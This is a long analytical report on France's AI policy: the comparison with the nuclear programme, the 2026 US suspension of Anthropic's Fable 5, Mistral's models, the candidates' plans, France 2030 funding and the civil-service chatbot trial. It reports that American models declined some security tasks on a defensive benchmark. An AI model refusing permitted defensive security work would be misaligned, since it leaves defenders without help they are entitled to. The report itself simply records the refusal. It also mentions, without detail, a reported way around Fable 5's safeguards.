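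The DGA leads the ministry's longer-term plan for research on military AI computers, and the CEA's weapons division takes part. Without a French or European alternative to Nvidia, however, AMIAD can offer very little protection if a supplier stops selling chips, though it can offer some if a supplier withdraws its software.

Rondepierre also said that AI spreads easily and that, "à l'inverse du nucléaire" (unlike nuclear technology), people can use it without first mastering a complex technology. One motivated person can run a large campaign of faked videos from a single computer. The CEA worked on something that few countries could obtain, whereas AMIAD has to prepare for adversaries who already have many of the same tools.

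Jean-Michel Jacques, who chairs the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, has observed that civilian innovations in AI feed military ones. By contrast, French plutonium separation was used first for the bomb and later in the power industry. A defence agency is therefore a less natural centre for a national AI effort than the CEA was for a nuclear one.

### From deterrence to public services

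When Lecornu made the comparison again in August 2026, he was responsible for the economy and public services as well as defence. This wider role probably explains much of the change in his message. Neither press account of his post mentions AMIAD or the armed forces.

Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, took up the military comparison on 19 June 2026, three days after Lecornu first announced his civilian measures. Opening a new AMIAD building at Bruz, she declared defence AI an essential security interest of the nation and said this put it at the same level as deterrence, intelligence or cryptography. Erkul Dayanç (2026) explains in *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'* that the designation lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures under European law, which Vautrin said could cut some delays from months to weeks. The practical effect is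 therefore on procurement, one of the weak points in AMIAD's first two years. The ministry also said it aimed to keep control over its technological dependencies, a more realistic goal than the independence Lecornu had promised in 2024.

His stated ambitions had also shifted. In March 2024 he spoke of France as one of three leading nations in AI. By February 2025 he spoke of leadership in Europe, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). A country could hold both positions at once, but leadership in Europe is easier to reach. The accounts of the August 2026 post give no ranking.

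GenIAl, which Lecornu promised in June 2026 to share with two civilian ministries, is the clearest link between his defence AI work in 2024 and his civilian measures in 2026. In 2024 he created an agency with a director, a site and a supercomputer, and committed €2 billion to defence AI. He gave the civilian measures about a third as much new money and left them to existing bodies.

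## The argument from independence

French politicians who compare AI to the atom are usually thinking about dependence. A country that relies on a foreign power for a decisive technology can lose it whenever that power changes its mind, so it should have its own. France's first nuclear power stations, which ran without American enriched uranium, reflected the same worry. The US government caused such a loss in June 2026, four days before Lecornu announced his AI measures.

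### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, late evening in Paris, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable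 way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied but objected that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could already do what the flaw allowed. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process for doing so.

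On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

The US government attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for its future models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department could bring the restrictions back. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

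French users lost very little in practice when the order ended their three days of access to Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that combines several tests of AI models into one index, gave Fable 5 a score of 60 on 16 June. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were still available to everyone, scored 56 and 55.

The way it happened was more worrying than the loss itself. A single letter, not aimed at France, took effect immediately and without warning. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If that view prevails in Washington, allies will probably have to expect more export controls.

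### The question in parliament

Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5* records that Paul Midy, an MP in Gabriel Attal's centrist group, put the nuclear comparison to the government on 16 June. Midy asked what the French would say if they learned that their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Donald Trump. He then asked the same about the take-off of France's Rafale fighter jets, and about its reactors and electricity. Each time he answered that the French would be "effarés" (aghast), and he said they should be just as aghast about AI.

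Midy recalled that de Gaulle decided in 1958 to equip France with the bomb and that everyone laughed at him. Midy said that France did it, though it took fifteen years and a great deal of money, and that it now had to make the same type of decision about AI. His account gives de Gaulle some credit that belongs to earlier governments, but fifteen years is about right for a full deterrent with submarines.

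Lescure, the economy minister, replied that the historical parallel seemed "pertinent". He called Fable 5 potentially very useful and also extremely dangerous, because someone might use it against France or deny France access to it. He said France therefore had to build a sovereign French and European AI by every available means, investing in research, infrastructure and companies. He hoped the coming election campaign would produce a debate about the next ten years, not only the next year.

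Another MP, René Pilato, had interrupted Midy to point out that some Rafale components now come from abroad. His remark shows that the complete independence Midy's examples assume is hard to find. France also owns and operates its bombs, jets and reactors, whereas Fable 5 is a service that Anthropic runs for its customers, and a supplier can stop a service in minutes. A country can guard against that by having a good enough model on its own machines, even if it doesn't match the best American model.

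Lescure was more relaxed about American power in his answer to another MP, Xavier Albertini, who had said AI was no longer a market but a weapon. In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, the minister predicted the order could backfire on the United States by pushing companies around the world to do without Anthropic. He also expected Washington to revise the order within days.

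Washington did reverse the suspension, though it took a little longer. A government that cuts off its own companies' customers also hurts itself, which should make long suspensions less likely. But the conditions for lifting this one all concerned American security and gave French users no assurance for the future.

### Lecornu's version and the break with Palantir

Lecornu had made his own version of the argument that morning, in his remark about partners able to turn off the tap. Journal du Net also quotes him as rejecting new strategic dependencies in digital technology and wanting to build "une véritable autonomie" (real autonomy).

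His most concrete example was the DGSI's decision to replace Palantir with ChapsVision. Lescure told Albertini that France was unplugging Palantir and that in fields such as defence it must depend only on itself.

The argument from independence is strongest for the DGSI. An intelligence service must consider both who can see its data and who can switch off its software, and a French supplier reduces both risks. The DGSI could also choose a French firm, but no French company offers an equivalent for buyers who want the most capable general-purpose model.

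### What a weaker French model is worth

Mistral AI is the obvious French alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. On 6 October 2026 it unveiled Mistral Large 4, its largest and most capable model. Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, and most cost much less to run.

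| Model | Developer | Index score, October 2026 | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral AI | 38 | $1.13 |

The gap with the frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is much larger. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gave Large 4 a score of 26 on a newer and harder version of the index. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mistral's earlier Medium 3.5 scored only 5 on the same version, so the company had still improved a lot.

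These figures weaken the case for France switching entirely to Mistral. The June order took four points away from French users for less than three weeks. If they gave up American models to avoid a repeat, they would lose far more points every day.

A better case for Mistral is that its models serve as insurance. By late November Large 4 was open-weight, so users could keep their own copies. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, says in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that cutting off access is much harder once copies of a model exist all over the internet. French ministries and companies could go on using the best American models while keeping Large 4 as a backup. They would hardly have needed it in June, but they would need it badly if Washington ever withdrew all the leading American models at once.

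In some fields a weaker model is also more useful than a stronger one that refuses to help. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, says that customers struggle to use closed models to defend against cyberattacks because they get limited access or none. The results in Tom's Hardware support him. Large 4 scored 82% on one demanding security test, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. Both American models had declined some security tasks. They did better than Large 4 on two other security tests, however.

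In Mistral's early results, its model also beats Astra on a test of legal work and at locating objects in satellite images, but trails it in programming. Mistral trained the model on unusually few chips, though they came from Nvidia.

The insurance argument has a gap, because France would not need to pay for a French model just to have one that nobody could withdraw. The Chinese models in the table are open-weight too, so France could download one, and neither Washington nor Beijing could take it back. Mistral itself has begun to offer its customers other developers' models, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms” any open-weight models* (2026), and Artificial Analysis lists one from the Chinese company Z.ai among them.

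A French developer adds the ability to make the next model. AI models become outdated quickly, and a country that only downloads them depends on foreign companies continuing to publish good ones. It also lacks engineers who know in detail how to train and modify them. Engineers lose such skills when they stop building, as French nuclear engineers did before Flamanville 3. Keeping this ability seems the best reason to support Mistral even while it trails its competitors, but that reason holds only if the company keeps developing advanced models.

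A weaker model therefore gives France partial independence. It can keep offices, hospitals and armies working during a cut-off, but it offers less protection against the other danger Lescure named, an adversary using a stronger model against France.

### Mistral, several suppliers or Europe

Lescure himself doubts that one company is enough. "If European AI comes down to Mistral, then we are lost," he told journalists in San Francisco in early September 2026, according to an Agence France-Presse report that Fakti.bg carried in Bulgarian. He called for a whole ecosystem to spread the risk.

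Journalists asked Lescure whether Mistral might stop developing the most advanced models and focus on supplying computing infrastructure. He expressed no preference, saying that Mistral might develop more foundation models or become a very efficient and profitable service company, and "we will see". Mistral had opened its first data centre in France and signed a commercial agreement with Microsoft, and was still developing models.

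This differs greatly from the nuclear programme, in which the state could decide what EDF built. The state holds its stake in Mistral indirectly, through the public investment bank Bpifrance, and Lescure said that companies do what they can and what they want. Later in September, Mistral raised around $3.4 billion at a valuation of about $24 billion. The money should help it compete, but the company also has more investors to satisfy.

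Buying from several suppliers is the cheapest precaution. On 12 June, a French company that used Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening. This works well against a narrow order or the failure of one firm, but less well against a broad change of policy in Washington, since the suppliers of the best models are all American. Adding French or Chinese open-weight models would cover some of that risk.

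A European effort would spread the cost and create a second developer. In June the European Commission chose an Italian-German consortium, which does not include Mistral, to build an advanced model on the EU's public supercomputers. This gives Europe the variety that Lescure wants, but from a strictly French point of view it replaces dependence on the United States with dependence on closer partners. France would have more say over decisions made in Europe than in Washington, but it would not have the sole control that it has over its nuclear weapons.

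### The presidential candidates

The president France elects in May 2027 will decide what happens to the effort Lecornu has announced. The candidate of the far-right Rassemblement national is now Marine Le Pen, not Jordan Bardella, who in June joined the calls for independence from the United States.

Le Pen, Bruno Retailleau, Attal, Édouard Philippe and Raphaël Glucksmann debated AI in Paris on 4 December, and all five called for "sovereign" solutions, according to Clubic's *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*. Mélenchon and the conservative David Lisnard did not attend. ABC Color's *El impulso a la IA a nivel europeo separa a Le Pen* (2026) reports that Le Pen leads the polls and that Mélenchon is currently best placed to face her in a second round.

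Retailleau, of the conservative party Les Républicains, makes the nuclear comparison most directly. In *Sur l’IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans* (Retailleau, 2026), he is asked about his wish to make AI "le nucléaire du XXIe siècle". He replies that nuclear power was a lever of sovereignty, whereas AI will be sovereignty itself, and that France has two years to avoid falling behind.

He would spend about €25 billion over five years and appoint a minister for AI attached to the prime minister. He also wants sensitive data stored in a cloud that meets SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's standard for cloud services, and vital infrastructure that can keep working when disconnected from the network. He accepts that France will need Europe for frontier models, but he would exempt local AI companies from European rules on AI and personal data for two or three years. He says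 in the same interview that he uses ChatGPT and Claude every day.

Attal, a former prime minister, distinguishes the race to build the best models, which he thinks the Americans are winning, from the race to spread AI through the economy, in which he puts China well ahead. He considers the second essential for raising wages. He thinks France still has time to compete in the first, but won't in five years. He tells those who would be content to use foreign models that the Americans and Chinese "vont nous racketter" (will extort money from us), as Boursorama's *Attal juge "sidérant" le peu de place de l'IA dans la présidentielle* (2026) reports. His point strengthens the argument from independence, because a supplier can exploit a dependent customer by charging high prices without cutting it off.

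Attal wants €200 billion invested over ten years, half public and half private, and wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing power from 3% to 20%, according to Politis' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στην κάλπη του 2027*. He proposes that a smaller group of willing countries go ahead, since agreement among all 27 EU members would take too long. Midy, who represented him at a debate in Marseille in September, said that €30 billion would let Mistral rival the American leaders.

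The camp of Philippe, another former prime minister, disagrees with Midy about the race itself. Laurent Marcangeli, who spoke for him in Marseille, said of French competition in large chatbots, "Nous n'y participons pas" (we are not taking part in it). Clubic's *Qui financera l'IA française, qui en récoltera les gains ?* (2026) reports that Marcangeli preferred robotics, health and defence. Philippe himself stresses that France's low-carbon electricity and distance from potential threats make it a good place for critical infrastructure. He supports European cooperation and wants data centres that are smaller and more numerous than American ones, and closer to the companies that need them.

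Le Pen was the only one of the five to argue that France can achieve technological sovereignty at the national level. She does not object to joint projects with other European countries, but she blames the EU for excessive regulation and cites the French defence industry as proof that a country can remain sovereign. She wants France to produce its own chips and says a lack of state orders has held this back. A state investment fund would let citizens put their savings into such projects. Any company building a one-gigawatt data centre would also have to add 250 megawatts of capacity, which a public financial institution could rent out to researchers, local authorities and businesses.

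**Glucksmann**, a social democrat, fears that France will become a "digital colony" of the United States and China. He compares AI to the printing press rather than the atom, and warns that the Ottoman Empire collapsed after refusing to adopt printing. He thinks French sovereignty depends on European power, so he wants public buyers to favour European products, and he criticises Le Pen for voting against such measures. He would also tax AI to help pay for social protection. The other four oppose the tax, saying it would make France fall further behind.

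Mélenchon, of the radical-left La France insoumise, puts more weight on public control. He wants AI to relieve people of hard work, and has called for a "French AI". According to Linternaute's *Débat de la présidentielle sur l'IA* (2026), he proposes an authority to check and authorise high-risk systems, and a moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres because of their energy and water use. His party also wants public infrastructure for sensitive data, as Entrevue's *Présidentielle 2027* reports from Marseille.

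The candidates also disagree about how AI should change the state that Lecornu wants to modernise. Retailleau counts on saving the equivalent of 300,000 public jobs, half of them by moving staff to other work. Philippe's figure is 250,000 and Attal's is 100,000. Le Pen and Glucksmann would keep the staff and have AI take over paperwork, so civil servants could spend more time with the public.

None of the main candidates proposes to leave advanced AI to the Americans, so the aim of independence will probably survive the election. Support for Mistral is less secure. Attal's camp would back the company heavily, Philippe's would stay out of the race Mistral is in, and Le Pen's plans depend more on chips and data centres than on any one model developer.

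## The €655 million and what it can buy

Lecornu's €655 million is far smaller than the sums Retailleau and Attal propose, and it comes from a programme that had committed more than three quarters of its money by spring 2026.

The government has described the uses of the €655 million only in broad terms. Maddyness, a start-up news site, lists them as AI infrastructure, computing capacity, research, technology companies and strategic industries. No public document seems to divide the sum among them. *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE published by ABC Color, gives the only timetable, with the extra investment running until 2030. That would be about €131 million a year if spread evenly from 2026.

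### How France 2030 pays

The French government's *Bilan financier du programme France 2030 et des Programmes d'investissement d'avenir (PIA)* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for awarding France 2030 money. The government opens a call for projects, a panel of experts examines the applications, and the prime minister gives final approval to the winners. One of four public bodies then signs a contract with each winner and pays in instalments. The four are the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which funds research, the environment agency ADEME, the investment bank Bpifrance, and the Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution. A few ministries and agencies, including the DGA, spend smaller sums directly.

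Grants, which recipients do not repay, made up 72% of the sums committed by 31 March 2026. Another 8% was repayable advances, and 12% was equity, meaning that the state bought shares. Most of the rest was interest on endowments whose capital the recipients cannot spend. Research relies more on grants, while mature businesses get loans or equity so that the state shares the risk with them. Very little has been repaid so far. Repayments in 2025 came to €16.7 million, all from advances.

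At each step the programme's accounts give a different total:

| Stage | What has happened | Billions of euros, 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The state has assigned the money to the programme | 54.2 |
| Committed | The prime minister has approved the winners | 42.0 |
| Contracted | A public body has signed with them | 36.6 |
| Paid | The winners have received the money | 18.1 |

Four and a half years after Macron launched France 2030, beneficiaries had received a third of its budget. Lecornu's announcement reserves money for AI, but in these accounts none of it counts as committed until he approves named projects.

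The government's "Pionniers de l'IA" call, which opened in September 2025, gives an idea of how quickly AI funding moves. According to a press release from info.gouv.fr, Anne Le Hénanff, by then the minister for AI and digital technology, and Bruno Bonnell, the secretary-general for investment, presented the 28 winners of its second round on 18 June 2026, two days after Lecornu announced the €655 million. Those companies had applied well before the announcement and still had to sign contracts and wait for instalments. Projects that depend on the new money are probably at an earlier stage, and many may not have applied yet.

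### Whether the money is new

Lecornu called the €655 million "additional". This could mean that France 2030 grew by that amount, or that AI will get a larger share of a programme that stayed the same size. The government does not seem to have said which, but the evidence favours the second reading.

France 2030 could cover the €655 million without an increase in its budget. At the end of March 2026 it had €12.1 billion left to commit. Its managers planned to commit €3.5 billion in 2026, €3.8 billion in 2027 and €1.4 billion in 2028, and said these targets could change as they reused money left over from earlier awards.

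Any increase in funding would also have appeared in the 2027 budget. Lescure told the Assemblée nationale on the day of the announcement that the following year's budget in particular would deal with the measures. But Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no new authority in the budget bill for France 2030 to commit money. Lescure had presented the investment to the Assemblée as a continuation of earlier plans.

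If so, the extra €655 million for AI comes out of funding for something else, and the government has not said what. AI also competes with other technologies for the programme's money. Less than four weeks before Lecornu's video, the French government's *Souveraineté technologique* (2026) promised a further €1 billion from France 2030, for 2026 to 2030, to quantum technology, which Lecornu has not compared to the atom. Together, the two promises would take about a seventh of what the programme had left to commit in March.

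### The 2027 budget

A French budget limits both how much the state may promise for each programme and how much cash it may pay out during the year. France 2030 has more freedom than most programmes. According to a Sénat report on the 2026 budget, its credits are exempt from the rule tying spending to a single year, and its projects do not follow the budget calendar. The paying bodies can therefore hold cash for later instalments. At the end of March 2026, the balances in the programme's accounts totalled about €3.5 billion.

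This cash makes France 2030 easy to cut. In late 2025 the government presented the Assemblée nationale's finance committee with a proposal to cancel €1.6 billion of the programme's credits, because the paying bodies still had money in hand. The 2026 budget then gave France 2030 €4.4 billion in cash, €1.1 billion less than planned, according to News Tank's *PLF 2027* (2026). On 11 June 2026, five days before Lecornu promised more for AI, two decrees cancelled further credits across the state budget.

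The cuts continued after the announcement. Journal du Net's *Le gouvernement limite la hausse des dépenses des ministères à 0,4%* reported that in July the government cut the programme's cash for 2027 by another €400 million, to €4.0 billion. In September Lecornu told ministers to freeze state spending outside defence at its 2026 level. Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu revoit à la baisse le budget 2027* puts the saving at about €1.5 billion and describes economic growth as close to zero.

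The government presented its budget bill on 1 October. Boero points out that none of its articles deals with AI and that the €655 million does not clearly appear in it. One programme in the bill shows exactly €655 million, but nothing confirms that this is the AI money. The bill keeps France 2030's cash at €4.0 billion.

The state can approve AI projects now and pay for them later, so less cash does not automatically mean fewer projects. But it cannot delay payment indefinitely. In the spring the programme's managers expected to pay out €5.8 billion in 2027, and most of the difference would have to come from cash the paying bodies already hold. Even before the July decision, the ANR had slowed its payments in early 2026 because it did not know how much cash the state would give it. New AI laboratories would join the projects already waiting for payment.

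Parliament had not settled any of this by 5 December 2026. The Assemblée nationale rejected the bill on 4 November. Libnanews' *Budget 2027* reports that the Sénat passed the revenue part on 29 November by 194 votes to 119 and was due to start on spending the next day. The Sénat should hold its final vote on 9 December, according to Journal du Net's *Les Républicains au Sénat demandent de revoir plusieurs mesures d'économies* (2026). Even if Lecornu forces a budget through under article 49.3, a new president with a majority could have parliament amend it after the spring election.

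### What earlier AI money achieved

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018, and its record helps in judging what a further €655 million can buy. The Cour des comptes, the state auditor, reviewed the strategy in November 2025 in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It found good results for research and companies, but poor results for almost everything that would bring AI to the rest of the country.

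The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, cost the state about €1.3 billion, although the auditors found the tracking of this money patchy. It created research centres, opened computing facilities and supported start-ups. The second phase, from 2023 to 2025, was meant to spread AI through the economy. The state planned €1.1 billion for it, a third less than it had first announced. Public finances had tightened, and the government also had to redirect money to generative AI, which it had not foreseen before ChatGPT.

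The auditors list real successes:

- France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, and ranked third in the world for research and training.
- More than 4,000 French researchers work on AI.
- The number of AI start-ups doubled from 2021 to more than 1,000, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. (A government brochure from February 2025 puts that year's total at €1.2 billion.)
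- At the start of 2023 France had one company working on generative models, and within months it had about ten.

It is hard to know how much of this the state caused. Private investors were putting a lot of money into AI everywhere in those years, and a ranking can change for many reasons. Still, France did best in research and advanced training, where the state had spent most steadily.

The state neglected the priorities that involve ordinary users. Support for companies that wanted to adopt AI was very modest, and the expected acceleration did not happen. Schools, universities and professional training had not caught up. The auditors called the results in public administration "très décevante" (very disappointing) and judged the state to be behind overall.

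Money was not the main obstacle. By 30 June 2025, with six months of the second phase left, the state had used only 35% of the €1.1 billion in credits. Most schemes had started slowly. The unused credits, about €715 million, exceeded the sum Lecornu announced a year later. The second phase had also lost roughly €550 million between the first announcement and the final plan, so most of his "additional" money would only make up for that earlier cut.

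The auditors wrote that AI demanded a "change of scale" seven months before Lecornu used the expression. They named five challenges that policy had not covered well enough: training people and preparing for changes in the labour market, adoption by companies, data, realistic ambitions in chips and other components, and AI in public services. The five uses of the €655 million overlap only partly with this list. They include computing, research and companies, where France had already made progress, but not training or adoption. Lecornu's other measures come closer to the auditors' advice, particularly the data platform, the chatbot and the promised lessons for lycée pupils.

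In a written question on 14 July 2026, the MP Valentin complained that the post of national AI coordinator, who leads the strategy, had stood empty for eight months, between July 2025 and March 2026. He attributes the finding to the auditors' report, but that report dates from November 2025, so at least the end date must come from elsewhere. Lecornu was prime minister for most of the vacancy.

Valentin asked which decisions the vacancy had delayed and what would prevent another vacancy. He also asked whether France had met its 2025 target of winning 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI, which runs inside machines and devices. A week later the government had not replied. Some work continued during the vacancy, including the opening of the "Pionniers de l'IA" call. But the auditors had described a system with many participants and complicated lines of responsibility, where a coordinator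 should be useful.

### How large the sum is

€655 million is substantial by the standards of French AI policy. The French government's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de nos quotidiens* (2025) puts France 2030 funding for AI at €3.3 billion up to February 2025, across nearly 700 projects. This is three times the auditors' figure for the second phase because it includes AI projects in every sector, such as health, farming and defence. Lecornu's money adds about 20% to that total (655 ÷ 3,300).

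The increase looks smaller beside the programme's earlier growth. In May 2024, an info.gouv.fr press release put France 2030's support for AI at nearly €2.5 billion. If the two figures count the same things, the total had grown by about €800 million in nine months, with no announced change of scale.

Past awards also show what the money could buy. France 2030 gave €360 million over five years to nine "IA clusters", university centres for AI research and teaching, and €87 million to a first group of 14 training schemes. With €655 million, the state could pay for all of these again and have about €208 million left for computing and companies. It could instead fund about 140 projects of average size, at €4.7 million each. Either would be useful to French research, but very unlike EDF's orders for identical reactors.

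France has about 69 million inhabitants, so it would be spending about €9.50 per person, or €1.90 a year until 2030. The government promised €1.3 billion, about twice the €655 million, to farmers hit by the 2026 drought.

Lecornu's €655 million looks much less impressive beside French spending on the atom. Between 1957 and 1961, a period of similar length, the state gave the CEA €7.5 billion in 2010 euros, more than eleven times as much. The gap would be wider if the €655 million were also converted to 2010 euros. The full cost of civil nuclear power up to 2010, including the reactors, was almost 290 times Lecornu's sum, though it covers half a century and includes much more than state money.

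Valentin cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, or $783 million a day on average. *France to Invest €655 Mln in AI*, a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, converts the French sum to $758 million, so American investors put in slightly more each day than Lecornu announced for several years. Even Mistral, a small company by American standards, raised more than four times Lecornu's sum in September.

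| Compared with | Amount | €655 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Second phase of the AI strategy, 2023–2025 | €1.1 billion | 60% |
| AI projects under France 2030, to February 2025 | €3.3 billion | 20% |
| CEA allocation, 1957–1961 | €7.5 billion (2010 euros) | 9% |
| Civil nuclear investment, to 2010 | €188 billion (2010 euros) | 0.3% |
| US private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | 0.3% |

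### Whether a small sum can matter

Patrick Martin, who heads the employers' federation MEDEF, welcomed Lecornu's announcement but thought the investment was too small compared with what France's competitors were spending, according to Maddyness. Albertini, the MP who called AI a weapon, told the Assemblée nationale that closing the gap with the United States and China required much more than extra funding. He said France had to plan for the whole chain, from talent and electricity to chips and models.

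Martin is plainly right if the aim is to build models that rival the best American ones. €655 million over several years would not be enough for that, however it was divided among the five headings. Lecornu invited this criticism by comparing AI to the atomic revolution, because France's nuclear programme did receive enough money to match its ambition.

Defenders of France 2030 reply that the state is not trying to pay for French AI alone. The French government's investment secretariat argues that public action cannot lastingly replace private initiative, and should encourage, stimulate and sometimes provoke it. On this view, a fairer comparison with private American investment would add to the public grant the private money it attracts, and perhaps the €109 billion of mostly private investment that France announced at its AI summit in February 2025.

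The programme's accounts partly support this argument. For each euro from France 2030, other funders have contributed €1.34, about €1.19 of it private. The figure is €1.81 for projects close to the market but only €0.53 for early research. At the average rate, the €655 million would attract about €880 million more, for a total of about €1.5 billion, which is roughly what American investors spent in a little over two days of 2025.

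The ratio also makes the state's spending look more effective than it is, because it counts everything partners put into a project, including money they would have invested anyway. A company that has already decided to build something still has good reason to apply for a grant. To measure how much investment the programme adds, the government would need to compare the companies it funded with similar ones it turned down.

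Public orders are a more promising way to get more from a small budget. A grant helps a company develop a product, whereas an order gives it revenue, a demanding customer and a reference to show other buyers. EDF supported the French nuclear industry this way. The DGSI's choice of ChapsVision is a small modern example. ChapsVision, which had revenue of €200 million in 2025, now hopes to supply many other public bodies.

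The state could do this for AI without adding to France 2030, by spending more of its ordinary budget on French products. Its best-known order so far is a chatbot for a million public employees, which will run on Mistral's models. Maddyness reports an expected cost of about €700,000, roughly a thousandth of the €655 million. This is a bargain for the taxpayer, but orders of that size will not finance the next French model.

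## The AI tools promised to civil servants, patients and researchers

Only one of the three tools in Lecornu's August post, Assistant IA, had clearly reached its users by December 2026. It cost roughly 70 cents per eligible employee. The health minister had presented an assistant for patients, but its trial does not seem to have begun. The public data platform had not appeared as a separate product, although DINUM was already connecting public data to AI assistants.

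### What Assistant IA does

The government opened Assistant IA, which it also calls L'Assistant, to state employees on 16 June 2026. It was part of a plan named "Notre IA" (our AI), according to Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026). David Amiel, the minister responsible for the civil service and public accounts, described the chatbot as a sovereign and secure equivalent of ChatGPT, according to Journal du Net's *L'Etat va déployer un assistant IA souverain pour un million de fonctionnaires*.

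Employees type a request or upload a document, and the chatbot summarises, drafts, rewrites or looks for information. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) gives the example of a human resources officer who pastes in a long legal circular and asks for a two-page note telling managers what to do. The officer then has to check that the note has not dropped an exception or changed the legal meaning.

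DINUM runs the interface, and Mistral AI supplies the model behind it. ChannelNews' *L'Etat français déploie Mistral AI auprès d'un million de fonctionnaires* reports that employees received Le Chat, but Le Chat, since renamed Vibe, is Mistral's separate commercial chatbot. The guide puts the free version of Vibe in the same restricted category as the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so a civil servant who pastes an internal memo into any of them is going against the guidance.

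DINUM also offers tools that transcribe meetings, and the foreign ministry shares Diplo IA, which translates documents in about 60 languages. According to DINUM's *L'Assistant*, links between the chatbot and La Suite, the state's set of office tools, were still in development. The chatbot therefore works mainly on what employees give it for now.

State engineers had earlier developed their own tool, Albert, and tested it in 48 France Services centres, where staff help the public with paperwork, but the trial was unsuccessful. Several unions had complained of faulty answers, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Fonction publique*. Amiel proposed trying again with a different tool for the centres' telephone advisers from autumn 2026.

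Buying the model from a company now fits general policy. On 5 February 2026 Lecornu signed a circular telling administrations to use shared or off-the-shelf software first and to develop their own only as a last resort. Stéphanie Schaer, the head of DINUM, explained the circular under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in April (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026).

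### What the trial found

DINUM and the finance ministry signed an agreement for the trial on 13 November 2025. The agreement, *Convention de délégation de gestion* (Ministère de l'économie, 2025), provides for a chatbot running on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version, and for up to €129,849 in funding from the ministry. The trial was partly meant to help the state decide what to buy from mid-2026. *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the choice, lists the six administrations that received the 10,000 licences: justice, finance, education, culture, higher education and research, and the prime minister's services.

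The official evaluation covers only the finance and justice ministries. Of the testers who answered, 75% found the chatbot useful for their job and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. Half used it at least once a week, and a further 41% at least once a month. They mostly asked it to produce something, such as a draft or a summary, and asked for information or advice much less often.

Most testers (57%) thought that other generative AI tools met their needs better than the chatbot, although 56% said they now used tools such as ChatGPT less often at work. One tester said ChatGPT gave fuller and better organised answers. According to Carbon's headline, the state has chosen an AI that meets employees' needs poorly. The survey supports a milder criticism, since most testers also found the chatbot useful.

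Two thirds of respondents said the chatbot saved them time, and about half of those put the saving at less than an hour a week. The evaluators also timed about 30 volunteers on two tasks. Each volunteer did one task with the chatbot and the other without it, and two independent markers graded the results out of 20.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
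| Replying to a chain of emails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising a six-page document | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The chatbot cut the time spent on the email by about 12% and on the summary by about 16%, and slightly improved the work. Each figure is based on only about 15 people, and the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique warns against generalising from them to the whole civil service. Expectations were much higher than these gains. Among the volunteers who had written the summary without AI, 89% thought it would have saved them time.

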